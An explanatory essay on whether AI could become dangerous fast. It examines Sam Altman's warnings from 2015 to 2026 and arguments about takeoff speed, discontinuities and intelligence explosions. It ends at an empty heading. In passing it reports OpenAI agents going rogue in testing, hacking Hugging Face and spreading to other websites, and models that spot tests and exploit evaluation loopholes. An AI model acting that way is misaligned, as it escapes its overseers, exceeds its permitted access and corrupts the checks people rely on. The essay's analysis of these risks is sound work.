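# Could AI become dangerous quickly? Sam Altman's warning and the arguments for and against it

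## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2015 he has argued, in varying words, that artificial intelligence (AI) does limited harm today but could become very dangerous within a short time. In September 2026 he told Axios that AI had gone "quite well so far" but that its makers were "sailing in unknown waters" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in November he called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Researchers disagree sharply about the warning, partly over facts about AI and partly because "dangerous" and "fast" can each mean several things.

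The claim has two parts, that the danger from AI is modest now and that it may rise quickly. Neither implies the other. Someone who thinks AI already does great damage through fraud and faked images can reject the first part and still expect a rapid rise. Someone who sees AI as a useful and fairly ordinary product can accept the first part and expect the danger to stay modest. A record of little harm so far is decent evidence about the present but rather poor evidence about the future, because there would be little harm at first whether the danger later rose steeply or never rose at all.

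*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, distinguishes risks that have already produced documented harms from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. Scams, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent belong to the first group, although systematic data on how common and serious they are remain scarce. These harms are serious for the people who suffer them, and are "modest" only in comparison with an engineered epidemic or AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. Some incidents have still been alarming. Altman's September interview came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

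With the word "may", the prediction is only that a rapid rise in danger is possible. Hardly anyone denies that, and no observation could refute it. The prediction becomes worth arguing about only if its defender specifies how likely the rise is, how long it would take, and what exactly would rise.

### Capability, harm and risk

AI's capabilities, the harm it causes and the risk it poses could each be rising. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because the same AI model does more with good tools, clear instructions and time to work. Capability therefore means what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. Harm is damage that has happened, such as stolen money or an injured patient. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its size.

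A risk can be large even if it has caused no harm so far. Suppose an accident would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year. It would kill an average of a thousand people a year, but there is a 99% chance that a whole decade would pass without a death. Anyone who judged the risk by the death toll so far would probably conclude that there was none.

Risk depends not only on capability but also on access (who can use the capability), intent (what they want to do with it) and defences (what stands in their way). Suppose the only person in a town who can pick locks is an honest locksmith, and there are no burglaries. The risk rises if the locksmith starts selling lock-picking kits or a thief moves in and takes lessons, and it falls if households fit better bolts, even though nobody has become better at picking locks than the locksmith already was.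 Likewise, a company that puts a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) online for anyone to download widens access in an afternoon without making the model more capable. A software maker that repairs a flaw lowers the risk from every AI system that could have exploited it.

This is why capability, risk and harm can increase at different speeds. Capability grows as research advances. Risk can grow faster than capability when access suddenly widens, or more slowly when defences keep up. Recorded harm usually comes last, because somebody has to do the damage and somebody else has to notice and count it.

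*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds a further delay. It argues that the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and adoption, when people and firms start using those products, each proceed on their own timescale. One survey it discusses found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old for this field, but there is generally a gap between trying a tool and relying on it.

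Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system without access to money, machines or networks has little power. They conclude that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and only to a small degree while companies develop it. If they are right, a sudden gain in capability during development need not bring a sudden increase in danger. The Hugging Face breach fits poorly with their conclusion, since those agents did their damage during testing.

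### Four meanings of "fast"

People who say that AI could become dangerous fast may have any of four processes in mind.

One is a jump off the trend. A household's internet connection might get slightly faster every year, then become fifty times faster in an afternoon when an engineer replaces the copper wire with optical fibre. No one could have predicted that jump from the earlier speeds. The AI equivalent would be a new method that makes a system far more capable than earlier systems suggested.

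Steep growth along a trend is different, because the earlier figures do indicate what is coming. Suppose influenza reaches a school and the number of pupils who have caught it doubles every three days: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128. The last three days bring as many new cases as the whole outbreak before them, although the growth rate stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such growth to Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but still dangerous to ski down.

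Slow, steady growth can also have a sudden effect when it crosses a critical level. This is called a threshold effect. A bath that fills by a centimetre a minute may leave the floor dry for forty minutes and overflow in the forty-first. Similarly, an AI system that gets a little better each month at guiding laboratory work might make no difference to an amateur for years, because the amateur always fails at some step, and then make a great difference once it can help with the last of those steps. To foresee this, one has to know the critical level as well as the trend.

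The remaining possibility is that AI's abilities grow slowly but people notice late, so the change seems sudden. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release.

These four may look the same to a person caught by surprise, and they may occur together, as when steep growth crosses a threshold that nobody was watching. However, they call for different evidence. A record of smooth test scores counts against jumps, but it doesn't rule out a steep climb later or show where the thresholds lie.

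### How to measure a jump

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts defines a "discontinuity", or jump off the trend, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

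Suppose an index of AI ability has risen by 10 points a year and stands at 100. If a new system then scores 130, the jump equals three years' progress, because 30 points divided by 10 points a year is three years. The same 30 points would equal fifteen years' progress on an index that had been rising by 2 points a year, and one year's progress on an index that had been rising by 30. For quantities that grow by doubling, we measure the jump as a ratio instead of a difference. If something has doubled every year and now leaps eightfold, the jump is also three years' progress, because three doublings make eight.

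AI Impacts finds that the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers technology in general. It lists ten events that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The count leaves out measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters made by a new brand, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress even though the change is trivial.

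As AI Impacts acknowledges, the definition requires judgement about how to extend the old trend. If an index gained 4 points, then 8, then 16 in successive years, a gain of 32 the next year fits a doubling pattern exactly. But someone who drew a straight line through the same three years would expect a gain of about 9 points, and would report a jump of more than two years. The frequency of measurement also matters, because a steep climb over the course of a year looks like a jump to anyone who tests only once a year.

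Continuous growth is growth without a jump off the trend, and it can still be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes a prediction by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI. In his example, AI that can make the economy grow by 50% comes before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably by some years. The growth is continuous because the weaker system comes first and has large effects of its own, however long the gap between the two.

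AI improving AI is a borderline case. Each step is only a little quicker than the one before, so the process is not strictly discontinuous, but AI Impacts grants that it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it if the steps shortened quickly enough.

### Takeoff, and the date at which it begins

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries.

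When takeoff begins is a separate question from how fast it goes. One forecaster might expect human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2048, which is an early start and a slow takeoff. Another might expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence three days later, which is a late start and a fast takeoff. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets out the possibilities as a two-by-two table, with AGI soon or late and takeoff slow or fast, and adds that many at OpenAI thought "soon and slow" the safest combination. Part of the reasoning was that the date and the speed may influence each other. If AGI came late, the new systems might be able to use a huge existing stock of computer chips at once, which would make takeoff faster.

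"Roughly human-level" is a vague starting point for measuring how quickly AI advances, because AI systems far surpass people at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, instead measures the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. Slow adoption by employers does not lengthen this period, because it is defined by what AI could do. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that it would last about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

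Many people had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", meaning that growth would be smooth, and the label has caused a good deal of confusion. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that smooth growth may well take less calendar time, because the AI available at each point helps produce more AI. Using "continuous" for the shape of the curve and "fast" for the time it takes is clearer, since an eighteen-month takeoff could be continuous and a thirty-year one could include a jump.

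### Three views, and where they part

On the sudden-jump view, a single advance or a very short burst of self-improvement takes AI far above its earlier trend, so a dangerous system follows a fairly harmless one with little in between. On the fast but continuous view, AI stays on a curve that becomes very steep once AI does the research that improves AI. On the gradual view, AI changes the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take that long to put a technology to use.

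Holders of the last two views set out where they agree in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do, as well as they do it but faster and cheaper. They also accept that if strong AGI came into use within ten years, nothing about it would be normal. They disagree about whether it can be reached soon.

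Much of that depends on how far AI can speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits lie outside the laboratory, in the slow process of learning from real use. They concede, in a passage quoted in the Asterisk essay, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

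Whether abilities rise smoothly or in jumps is a separate question. It matters most for the sudden-jump view, the only one that requires a break in the trend. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but considers the question open.

In the Asterisk essay, all the contributors expected AI to match or pass experts on most existing tests within a few years. They also agreed that test scores overstate how useful AI is in real work, but disagreed about how much. On any of the three views, the danger could still rise suddenly, because AI need not be good at whole jobs to cause harm. It could be enough for AI to cross a threshold in one harmful skill while defences do not improve.

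The last question is whether people would have warning and enough time to act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. How long governments can safely wait depends on which kind of "fast" they face. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change to take decades, treat reducing uncertainty as a top policy goal. Someone who expects a jump cannot count on having the evidence before the danger arrives.

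## What Altman has said since 2015, and the objections to it

The claim that AI could get dangerous fast is a summary of Altman's position, not a quotation. His statements over eleven years differ a good deal in how soon he thinks the danger could come and in what he means by "fast".

### From 2015 to 2025

Altman first set out the fear in two blog posts in early 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of one of his later interviews, notes that he co-founded OpenAI ten months afterwards. In the posts he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger, but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine might need the resources people live on for some other goal, and get rid of people with as little malice as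 they feel towards the bacteria they wash off their hands.

Altman did not commit to a speed. He said progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or it might be so gradual that people would barely perceive it. The sudden rise he described would still follow a trend, which he called a "double exponential", because computers and human-written programs improve exponentially and self-improving software would add another exponential. A quantity that doubles every year runs 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, while one that grows double-exponentially might run 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, each number being the square of the one before. The squares follow a single rule throughout, but someone who had seen only 2, 4 and 16 would be unlikely to guess that 65,536 was two steps away. Altman offered no measurements to show that AI was on such a curve.

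In the same post, Altman allowed for a real jump in capability, since he thought researchers might be one algorithm away from imitating human intelligence. He also allowed that people might notice progress late, complaining that they redefine intelligence whenever a program masters chess or a quiz show and so persuade themselves that nothing is happening. He was listing possibilities more than making a forecast, and he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away.

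In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, TechSpot reported tweets in which Altman warned of "potentially scary" AI and said he expected society to adapt to AI tools very quickly, which he thought mostly good. "Fast" here describes adoption, which is not one of the four meanings. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which he published the same month, returned to the speed of AI itself. Altman preferred an early AGI with a slow takeoff, but he expected even a transition that began slowly to go quickly in its final stages. This is perhaps the closest of his statements to the claim that a modest danger could grow rapidly. "Fast" there means steep growth, driven by AI that speeds up its own development.

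Altman was far more reassuring at a *New York Times* conference in December 2024. According to Beebom (2024), he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and he said many of the safety concerns would not arise at that moment. He expected the world to go on mostly as before, with a faster-growing economy, and a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence, which amounts to a slow takeoff. Altman had not withdrawn his 2015 warning, which was always about superhuman machines, but he now expected a period of calm first.

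Altman took the same line in "The Gentle Singularity", a blog post of June 2025. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, summarizes the post as arguing that the change would be gradual, with each new ability becoming routine. Altman wrote that exponential progress looks vertical to those looking ahead and flat to those looking back, but is one smooth curve. He was now treating the "vertical" of 2015 as partly an effect of the observer's position on the curve.

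### The statements of 2026

Altman's forecast changed in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful. His reason was that the AI OpenAI used internally was already speeding up the company's research. He was again predicting steep growth, but now he also made a claim about how long takeoff would last. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the long continuation he had described about fourteen months earlier.

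On a podcast in July, Altman said that we were "in the singularity" and that he expected it to be hugely positive. His remark implies that takeoff has begun but doesn't indicate how fast it will be. He made it within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and some people took the break-in as confirmation of his claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a sceptic, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, who pointed out that the agents were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

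Altman's tone grew darker in September, when he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", though he added that the tools for handling them were also improving. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports him as saying that the pace of improvement from one model to the next had increased. An unreleased OpenAI system had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he had not expected this so soon. Days later he said the public's fear was justified (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

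*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Altman on "two ways AI progress could go very badly". In an October interview with Politico, which 虎嗅网 summarizes, he described two such ways: people could lose control of AI, or a few people could gain too much power over it in the name of safety. Only the loss of control resembles his 2015 warning, because power could become concentrated without any rapid advance in AI.

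Altman made his clearest use of a threshold in another October interview, with *Vanity Fair*. According to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, he said that a year earlier OpenAI might reasonably have released a slightly unsafe model, on the view that nothing very bad would follow, but that this was no longer so. A model with the same flaw could now do more damage. He added that policymakers had not yet felt how steep the exponential was, and that the next serious failure would probably catch the world off guard. He also predicted a "tsunami" of cyberattacks from open models, which anyone can download, so at least part of that danger would come from wider access.

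On 30 November, Altman called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Landymore reports that he wants the limits to rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grow, and that he thinks it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the meantime. Altman did not say how fast the danger would come, but his proposal assumes that developers would have time to see a system approaching the limit. If AI advanced in large jumps, a new system might be well past the limit before anyone had tested it.

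Altman's timeline has changed the most since 2015, from probably decades away to now. He left the speed of AI progress open in 2015, described it as slow in 2024 and 2025, and described it as faster in 2026. The mechanism he describes has barely changed. In 2015 it was software that improves itself, and in 2026 it was OpenAI's models helping with OpenAI's research. He has never treated sudden jumps as more than a secondary possibility.

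He has also consistently asked for rules on the most powerful systems, although the details have changed. In 2015 he suggested that self-improving software should need human approval for each round of improvement. In 2023 he proposed to the US Congress an agency that would license the strongest models and could revoke their licences. By October 2026, 虎嗅网 reports, he wanted limits and tests for the most advanced models but opposed licences for models a generation or two behind, even if leaving those unlicensed led to some bad things.

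### How modest the danger is now

Altman told Axios in September that "it has all gone quite well so far" and better than people had expected. Some of those people, including Altman, had thought there was a serious chance of extinction, so doing better than they expected is a low standard. Documented harms would be a better test, but there are no good totals for them.

One of the better counts of harm from AI comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down. It identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of this abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These counts depend on where and how hard analysts look, so the true increase could be smaller or larger than 260-fold. Even so, a grave harm seems to have gone from rare to common in about a year, during a period that Altman describes as going well.

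Most other harms are hard to attribute to AI. No one can tell from a fraudulent email alone whether AI wrote it, and some victims would have fallen for a human-written one anyway, so nobody knows how many people lost money because of AI. This uncertainty matters because so many people use the technology. 虎嗅网 puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. If, hypothetically, one user in 100,000 came to serious harm each week, that would be 12,000 people a week, even if everyone else had a good experience. We can therefore infer little about the total harm from a good average experience.

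"Modest" is also partly a judgement about which harms are worth accepting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman thinks the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, though not a serious loss of control. In the *Vanity Fair* interview he compared AI to aviation, where strict rules have not ended crashes, and said that politics, not technology companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. The comparison is reasonable, but airline passengers choose to fly, while a teenager whose classmates fake a nude picture of her has not chosen the risk and may get none of the benefit.

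All this concerns harm that has already happened. On risk, Altman no longer seems to hold without qualification that the danger is modest. He told Shontell that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, posed no existential danger, but he also said that the Hugging Face breach had put OpenAI "in a different league". When reports emerged that models had turned up on a dozen other websites, he called it all bad but resisted the phrase "total loss of control". He has also said that a slightly unsafe release is no longer tolerable. Together, these remarks suggest revising the claim. AI has caused no catastrophe, and its recorded harms are serious but limited. However, the risk from a careless release by a leading laboratory was probably not modest by late 2026, and had been much lower a year earlier.

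### Attention to present harm

In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. An article in Fortune (2023) criticized the statement, as critics had an earlier open letter, for directing attention to possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones, such as propaganda and biased systems. The article added that a risk can be large enough to concern a whole society without threatening to end it.

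The objection depends on attention being fixed, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants shown headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which continued to worry people more. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, where debate time is limited, and it does not address who gets research money.

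A common reply, which is sometimes right, is that the same measures help with both kinds of danger. Outside testers who examine a model for hacking skill may also find that it helps with fraud, and a duty to report accidents covers small ones as well as large. But tests of the newest models do little for someone wrongly rejected by ordinary hiring software, and a scammer does not need the newest model. The objection therefore seems stronger against the rules Altman favours than against his warnings. If governments regulate only frontier models, on the ground that only those could cause a catastrophe, they leave many of the systems that do harm today unregulated. Altman openly accepts this drawback, but his critics can fairly answer that other people will suffer the harm.

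### Motive

Altman runs a company worth $730 billion that sells the technology he warns about. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a chief executive who sounds responsible may get to help write the rules. The 2023 Fortune article made this complaint about the extinction statement, which made the technology sound impressive and committed its signatories to nothing. Some people even called it a marketing stunt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Landymore compares Altman's latest worry about the pace of AI to a headline from a satirical newspaper, and implies that Altman himself is in a position to do something about it.

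Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, argues more carefully that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently. There is some evidence that Altman's warnings have done so. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in words quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that Altman also put off the company's stock market listing, partly over safety. Neither decision proves much about motive. OpenAI loses less by delaying a model than by cancelling it, and it had a commercial reason to delay the listing, because it is a bad time to sell shares in an AI company when the public fears that AI will kill everyone.

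The date of the first warning is better evidence. In early 2015 Altman had no AI company to promote, and he already held the central belief. He may later have found it useful, but he is unlikely to have invented it to sell ChatGPT. His proposals also don't look like a simple attempt to shut out competitors. Rules that apply only at the frontier would fall on OpenAI and its strongest rivals, and spare a small firm two generations behind. They would also spare OpenAI's older models, so they would not be much of a sacrifice for the company.

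Some critics say that talk of extinction is marketing or a way to keep out newcomers. Altman replied in the *Vanity Fair* interview that some people do use the risk as an excuse to concentrate power, but that this does not make the risk unreal. He is right that a warning can be both self-serving and true. The critics' objection is still a reason to give Altman's word less weight. It applies to his reassurances as well as his claims about AI's power, since "it has gone well so far" is as convenient for OpenAI as "our next model will astonish you". Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the laboratories "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

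Altman's warning is more credible because people with different interests give it too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Former employees have their own reasons to speak, as Umoh observes, including a wish to be forgiven for having taken part, but they aren't trying to sell OpenAI's products.

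### More chips and a slow takeoff

Altman's actions may also conflict with what he said in 2023, when he favoured an early AGI partly because fewer spare chips would be available to it. OpenAI has since set out to build data centre campuses that draw gigawatts of power, as much as large power stations supply. Fortune (2026) quotes him as wanting to "flood the world with intelligence".

If the first AGI needs one hall of chips to do the work of a thousand researchers, a company with ten halls gets the equivalent of ten thousand researchers on the day the system is ready, and a company with a hundred halls gets a hundred thousand. If AI research drives takeoff, companies with more halls should expect it to happen faster. Each new data center campus would then make the slow takeoff that Altman considered safest in 2023 a little less likely.

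His defenders can reply that the danger lay in idle chips. If companies use every chip as soon as it arrives, AI improves along with the hardware and no reserve builds up for a later system to seize. That is a fair point about chips that already train new models. But many chips in a modern data centre run models that answer customers' questions, and the owner could quickly move a good part of them to research. Those chips are a reserve even while they are in use. Altman's position in October 2026, as 赵 reports it, was that investment in computing and standards of safety must rise together. This addresses how safe the larger systems would be, but not how much sooner they would arrive.

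If the criticism is right, Altman has acted inconsistently with his warning, but that is no reason to think the warning is false.

### Whether calm could count against the claim

The most philosophical objection is that nothing could prove Altman's claim wrong. A disaster would fit his warning, but so would a period without one, because he said the danger would be modest before it rose rapidly.

How much calm years count against the warning depends on which version of it is tested. One forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of causing a great disaster each year, and another might give it 1%. Five calm years have a probability of about 33% if the first forecaster is right (0.8⁵) and about 95% if the second is. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should therefore, after five calm years, give the first only about a 26% chance of being right. But those years don't count against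 a forecaster who predicts no disaster until AI crosses a critical level and a great deal of trouble after that, because this forecaster also expected them to be calm.

Altman's position is mostly of this last kind, and some of his wording makes it even harder to test. In the *Vanity Fair* interview he called the chance that AI ends civilization "non-zero", which would be true even if the chance were one in a trillion. He told Shontell that a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable, but he didn't give his own estimate. His record as a whole has a similar problem, because he has predicted both a vertical rise and a gentle one, and either outcome would match one of his predictions. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that under the gentle prediction, every new ability can be taken as another sign that the transformation has begun.

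Even if nothing alarming has happened yet, we can test a warning about AI by checking for what should happen before the danger arrives. Geologists who warn that a fault will slip cannot point to recent earthquakes along it, but they can measure the strain building up in the rock, and they would have to withdraw the warning if there were none. Altman has said that AI is speeding up OpenAI's research and that each model improves on the last by more than the one before did. If either claim turned out to be false, the case for a fast takeoff would be considerably weaker, however calm or alarming the news. Jackson's two conditions, that an AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself, are useful for the same reason, because we can check whether they have been met.

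## The case for a sudden jump

Altman has mostly warned of steep growth. Other people expect something more abrupt, in which a system far above all earlier ones appears within weeks, days or even hours. Their reasoning goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued roughly as follows:

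1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The last step does not follow. Suppose the machine's first redesign adds 10 points of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine never stops improving, but it never gains more than 20 points in total. Good also begins with a machine that is already superhuman, so his argument cannot show that AI would reach that level suddenly. It does identify a feedback loop, and later writers have tried to show that the loop is strong.

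### Bostrom's relation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote the loop as a simple equation, dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the skilled effort applied to improving it (O, or "optimization power") divided by the effort each further gain requires (R, or "recalcitrance").

While people do all the work, O depends on the number and skill of the researchers. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself does most of the work of improving itself. After that, O rises with I, and the speed of improvement depends on how R changes.

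| Effort | Difficulty | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | The same gain every year |
| Rises in proportion to ability | Rises in proportion to ability | The same gain every year |
| Rises in proportion to ability | Constant | Ability doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion to ability | Halves whenever ability doubles | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
| Constant | Collapses at one point | A jump |

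In the fourth case, if ability starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year, it reaches 2 after five years, 4 after another two and a half, and 8 after another fifteen months. The formula gives an infinite value after ten years, so it must stop applying before then. The curve still contains no jump, because it follows one formula throughout.

A jump requires a sudden change in effort or difficulty. Suppose researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and each point of ability takes 100 units, so the system gains one point a year. If a discovery cuts the effort needed per point to one unit, the same researchers gain 100 points in the next year, a century of progress at the old rate. Bostrom thought this could happen if researchers found a single key insight they had long missed. It could also happen if many chips sat idle until someone wrote a program that could use them.

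The relation is true by definition. It would hold equally well if the difficulty rose steeply, which could happen because researchers usually take the easy gains first. Predicting a jump therefore requires a separate reason to think the difficulty will fall sharply.

### Apes and humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, finds such a reason in evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains have much the same parts. Humans have nevertheless gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way there. His argument runs like this:

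1. Natural selection adds useful genes slowly, so fairly few changes separate a human brain from that ancestor's.
2. Those changes let people master chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor had ever needed, so evolution cannot have selected for each skill separately.
3. There are therefore designs for minds in which a small alteration brings a vast gain in what the mind can do.
4. AI developers are searching among designs for minds, and may come across such an alteration.
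5. So a modest step in AI research could bring a vast gain in ability.

Paul Christiano gives the best reply. He argues that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence, and that a quality nobody is selecting for can change very quickly. A carmaker that cares only about speed might double the luggage space by accident when it redesigns the body, but one that has competed on luggage space for twenty years has no such gain left to find. AI companies compete to make their systems useful at many things, so they are less likely than evolution to miss a large gain in generality. They would probably build it in early, while their systems were still weak in other ways.

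Yudkowsky accepts that companies aim at generality and that AI's path should therefore look somewhat different. But he rightly points out that a different path need not be smooth, and that a company can take only the gains it knows about. Christiano's reply makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Christiano also doubts that the change was small, which the third step requires. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he thinks the difference between the species is mostly one of scale, with culture then letting each generation build on the last. The equivalent in AI would be training ever larger models, which companies do in stages. Yudkowsky objects that elephants have larger brains than people do, and that a big dinosaur could have supported a big brain more easily than an ape could. He concludes that brain design must have improved before greater size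 became useful.

That is a good argument that design improved at some point between the dinosaurs and us. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, argued to Yudkowsky that it did not show a major improvement between apes and humans. He agreed that his model did not require one, though he still expected that many changes had occurred. The comparison is much weaker if the crucial changes were spread over a hundred million years.

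### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's other comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Two piles that differ by a few bricks might have factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a burst of 1,000 neutrons would have died out in the first pile and grown to about 22 million in the second.

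Self-improvement could work the same way. Each improvement an AI makes to itself may help it find others. The process keeps growing if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one other, and dies out if that average is even slightly below one. So a small gain in skill could take an AI from minor self-improvement to runaway self-improvement. Christiano had argued that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones. Yudkowsky replied that they might come only a month before, or an hour.

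The pile is a good example of a threshold effect, but anyone with a neutron counter can detect the threshold approaching. At a factor of 0.9, each neutron fed into the pile leads to 10 in all; at 0.99 it leads to 100, and at 0.999 to 1,000. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used the rising count to predict when the pile would go critical. An AI close to the threshold should likewise multiply the results of the people working with it, and its developers would notice if they were measuring those results.

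A round of AI improvement may also take weeks of training and testing, whereas a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each round took three months, doubling at a factor of 1.001 per round would take more than 170 years. An AI's improvement could run away within days only if the AI cleared the threshold by a wide margin or found improvements that take almost no time to make.

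### A missing part

Some machines do nothing until the last part is in place. Yudkowsky observes that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. If general intelligence also needs several parts working together, the parts could accumulate steadily while the system as a whole improved little, until the final part made everything work at once. That part might come from a small team, since many inventions have come from places where few people were investing.

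Christiano's reply is decent here too. He argues that the first working version of an invention is usually poor. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day lasted 59 seconds, and aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered much. He grants that one innovation can bring a big jump, and he eventually estimated that AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and other board games, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go. But few people had worked on Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. Where thousands of well-paid people are already looking for improvements, somebody has usually found the easy ones. This argument has become stronger since 2021 because far more people now work on AI.

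MIRI also argues, in *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), that AI as general as a person would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Its reasons are that nothing stops AI at human level and that computers usually become far better than people at any task they can do at all. According to the paper, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest.

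But professionals are only the top of the human range. Christiano pointed out that programs took decades to go from strong amateur to world champion in both chess and Go. A Go program can also play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. A system learning to run a laboratory or win an election has no rules that score its attempts this clearly, and it may have to wait months for evidence of whether it was right.

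### When abilities outrun aims

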